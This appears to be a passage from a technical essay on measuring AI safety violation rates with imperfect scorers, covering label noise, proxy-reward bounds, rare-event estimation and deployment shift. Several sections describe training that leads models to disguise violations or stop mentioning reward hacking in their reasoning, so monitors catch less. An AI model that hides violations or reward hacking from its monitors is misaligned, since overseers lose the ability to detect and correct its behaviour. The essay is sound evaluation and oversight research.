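Wrong labels do the least harm when they are random. Suppose each label is flipped with the same probability ν, below one half, in every case. A detector with a real error rate of R then has a measured error rate of ν + (1 − 2ν)·R. If 20% of labels are flipped, detectors with real error rates of 5% and 10% have measured rates of 23% and 26%. Differences between detectors shrink to 60% of their real size, but their order stays the same.

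The best rule doesn't change either. An output with probability η of being unsafe is labeled unsafe with probability ν + (1 − 2ν)·η, which is above one half exactly when η is. Minimizing a calibrated loss over unrestricted scores therefore still gives the Bayes rule for the real labels, but the guarantee is weaker. With 20% of labels flipped, an output whose real label is certain has a 20% or 80% chance of being labeled unsafe, and the bound on the excess error rises from 1.44 to 5.2 times the excess logistic loss.

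One-sided grading mistakes change the best decision rule. If graders miss 40% of unsafe outputs and never raise a false alarm, an output with a 75% chance of being unsafe gets the label "unsafe" only 45% of the time, so a detector trained on these labels with a 50% threshold passes it. A developer who knows the 40% figure can compensate by lowering the threshold to 30%. The same mistakes don't change which of two systems measures as safer, because each measured rate is 60% of the real one.

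### When training changes the detection rate

All of this assumes that d and a stay constant, but training can shift a system's outputs toward violations that the scorer misses.

Suppose real violations fall from 10% to 9% during training, while the share of them that the scorer detects falls from 90% to 30%. With no false alarms, the measured rate falls from 9% to 2.7%. A developer who still believes that the scorer detects 90% of violations would estimate the real rate at 3%, a third of its true value.

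The detection rate can fall this far without any change to the scorer. Suppose it catches every blatant violation and 20% of disguised ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant violations | 8.75% | 1.125% |
| Disguised violations | 1.25% | 7.875% |
| Real violation rate | 10% | 9% |
| Measured violation rate | 9% | 2.7% |

Replacing a blatant violation with a safe answer lowers the expected number of flags by 1, and replacing it with a disguised violation lowers it by 0.8. If disguising the violation is easier, or keeps more of the reward for helpfulness, training will favor it.

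As with the acceptance tests, the evidence is in the outputs the scorer didn't flag. Before training, 1.1% of those outputs are violations, and afterwards 6.5% are. A random sample of 200 would contain about 2 violations before training and 13 after. Checking only the flagged outputs would miss this increase, since all of them are real violations both before and after training.

Something similar happened at Google, where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning during a training run, as Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms related to reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs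 of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If a monitor read the reasoning and caught every hack mentioned there, its detection rate would therefore have fallen from 88.8% to 63.6%. If hacks became 26% more common, as the solutions suggest, the number it caught would still have fallen by about 10%. The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the drop.

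### How far can training go?

Training against an imperfect scorer often helps at first. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines when it starts to hurt, using a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In the model, several good features compete for limited resources, and the proxy counts only some of them. Maximizing the proxy drives every uncounted feature to its lowest possible value, because any resources used on those features could raise the proxy instead.

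This doesn't always make things worse overall. In one of Neth's examples, two features x and y matter equally, but the proxy counts only x. Neither feature can go below zero, and limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy is highest at x = 4.25 and y = 0. Moving to that point raises the total of x and y from 4 to 4.25 for a system that starts with 2 of each, but lowers it from 6 to 4.25 for one that starts with 3 of each. So a model that already does well on harms the scorer ignores has more to lose from this kind of training.

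Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved a bound on how much harm training on a proxy can do. They make two assumptions:

- On the outputs of the starting model, the proxy reward and the true reward have a positive correlation r.
- The trained model never does anything that the starting model has no chance of doing.

The theorem is then

(gain in true reward)/σ ≥ (1/r)·[ (gain in proxy reward)/σ̃ − √((1 − r²)·χ²) ],

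where σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards on the starting model's outputs. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far training has moved the model. To calculate it, divide each output's probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model, average this ratio over the trained model's outputs, and subtract 1. For a system that acts over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues use the frequencies with which it reaches each state and takes each action there.

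The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the starting model's outputs. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, training can't raise the average remainder by more than √χ². Any gain in the proxy beyond √((1 − r²)·χ²) must therefore come from the true reward.

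In the example with disguised violations, the true reward is −1 for a real violation and the proxy is −1 for a flag. Their correlation before training is 0.94. The measured rate falls by 6.3 points, or 0.220 standard deviations. If training only changes how common each kind of response is, χ² is 0.42 and the subtracted term is 0.214. The theorem then guarantees that real violations fall by at least 0.2 points, and in this example they fall by 1 point.

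The developer needs reliable labels only for the starting model's outputs, to estimate r, but the limit on χ² is restrictive. Even removing every flag in the example would improve the proxy by only 0.314 standard deviations, so the theorem can't guarantee any improvement unless χ² is below 0.9. Long responses make it difficult to stay within that limit. If a response has 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and training shifts each one independently with a χ² of only 0.01, the whole response has a χ² of 1.01⁵⁰⁰ − 1, or about 144. The theorem is most useful when the starting model already behaves well fairly often, because training can't make a very rare behavior common without exceeding the limit. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any better model exists within the limit.

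Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning usually penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead of χ². The KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio. If training raises the probability of one response from 0.01% to 10%, that response adds about 100 to χ² but only 0.7 to the KL divergence. A KL penalty therefore penalizes a model much less for concentrating on a few responses it used to give very rarely.

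Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five settings. In one, a traffic simulator, the true goal was short commutes and the proxy was average speed. Without a penalty, the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars behind them on the ramps waited indefinitely. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Setting | Starting policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
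|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes (grid world) | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In all five settings, training on the proxy without a penalty did worse than not training at all. The χ² penalty on states and actions beat the starting policy in every setting, though its lead over the KL penalty for the language model was smaller than the variation between runs. These results use whichever strength of each penalty scored best on the true reward, which a developer normally can't measure. For the language model, the "true" reward was also a learned model, larger than the proxy, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough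 training could exploit it too.

### Counting violations that almost never happen

If a developer tests n random outputs and finds no violations, the real rate may still be above zero. A model with violation rate p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean outputs, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, which gives an upper limit of about 3.7/n.

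The upper limit on the violation rate also depends on what share of violations the scorer catches. If it catches only half, zero flags in n outputs gives an upper limit of 6/n. If its detection rate on the trained model is unknown, zero flags gives no upper limit.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed how much a single test can miss in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small safety-trained models. They first generated one response per request by always choosing the most probable next token, then sampled 10,000 responses per request. A judge model scored each response for harm.

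| Model | Requests with a harmful response: single response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many samples, even a very accurate judge can produce misleading results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response for 63% of requests to a model that never responded harmfully. The Olmo result suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, because a false-alarm rate above about one in 50,000 would have produced more hits than Olmo had. False alarms therefore can't explain most of the Llama and Qwen figures, unless the judge is much less accurate on those models' responses.

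Sampling 10,000 responses to every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, which draws responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for the change. They create this version by activation steering. They compare the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, take the difference between the averages, and add a multiple of it while the model generates text. The estimate of the violation rate for one request is then

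(1/k)·Σ h(x)·P(x)/Q(x),

where k is the number of sampled responses, h(x) is 1 if the judge finds response x harmful and 0 otherwise, P(x) is its probability under the original model, and Q(x) its probability under the unsafe version.

For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version does so 20% of the time. Among 500 responses from the unsafe version, about 100 are harmful. If each has a weight P/Q of 0.0005, the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, or one in 10,000. If we sampled 500 responses from the original model instead, we would have only a 5% chance of seeing a harmful one. In practice the weights vary a lot, so the estimate is noisier. Angell and colleagues report that this method matches brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

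The method assumes that the unsafe version can produce every response that the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing some of the original model's probabilities into the unsafe version, or by switching back to the original model after the first few tokens. The estimate is then correct on average, but a single estimate can still be far off. Suppose half of the harm in the example comes from a kind of answer that the unsafe version gives once in 100,000 samples. Nearly every set of 500 samples will miss it, and the estimate will be half the true rate. When one does appear, it has a weight of 5, and the estimate is about a hundred times too high.

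The estimate also depends on the judge's verdicts and applies only to one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording, not meant to attack the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. They therefore estimate the risk for many requests and use extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, to predict the average and worst-case risk for new ones.

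Nazeri and colleagues instead compute a lower limit on the probability of harm, with no sampling error. A language model assigns each response an exact probability, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a search finds several different harmful responses, the sum of their probabilities can't exceed the total probability of harm. They also guide the search by steering toward harmful text, but if the steering works badly, the limit is still valid, only lower than it could have been.

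To account for more responses, Nazeri and colleagues assume that once the beginning of a response is harmful, every continuation is harmful too. A harmful opening with a probability of 0.00004 then adds 0.00004 to the limit. A second harmful opening with a probability of 0.00003 raises the limit to 0.00007, as long as neither opening is the start of the other. The assumption suits dangerous instructions, which remain dangerous whatever comes next. It suits a false medical claim less well, because the next sentence may correct it.

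The lower limit is only as reliable as the scorer, which Nazeri and colleagues assume is always right. A high limit can show that a model is too dangerous to release, but a limit near zero may only mean that the search failed. Like Angell and colleagues' estimate, the limit applies to a single prompt and particular sampling settings. On one prompt, Nazeri and colleagues found no harmful samples at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0, where the model produces less probable tokens more often.

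### After deployment

A correct measurement can also go out of date. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, distinguish the training distribution from the deployment distribution. A model can do well on the first by relying on patterns that don't hold in the second. They cite an image classifier that learned to associate insects with leaves and failed when insects appeared on unusual backgrounds.

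The violation rate can change when the mix of requests changes, even if the model responds to each kind of request as before. Suppose 99% of requests are ordinary and lead to violations 0.1% of the time, and 1% are disguised harmful requests that lead to violations 20% of the time. The overall rate is about 0.3%. If disguised requests become 5% of the total, the overall rate rises to about 1.1%.

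A developer can allow in advance for some change in the mix of requests. If no kind of request becomes more than k times as common, and the model behaves the same way on each kind, the violation rate can't rise by more than a factor of k. Here k is 5, so the limit is 1.5%. For kinds of request that never occurred in testing, no such k exists, and the old measurements provide no limit.

Maier and colleagues add that a model can change its own inputs, an effect called performativity. Their example is a recommendation system whose suggestions alter what users do. Refusals can likewise change the requests a chatbot receives, since a user who is refused may try other wordings and share one that works. The scorer's detection rate can then fall along with the model's safety, because the new requests produce responses unlike those the developer used to check the scorer. A developer who wants a current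 violation rate therefore has to keep labeling random samples of real traffic.
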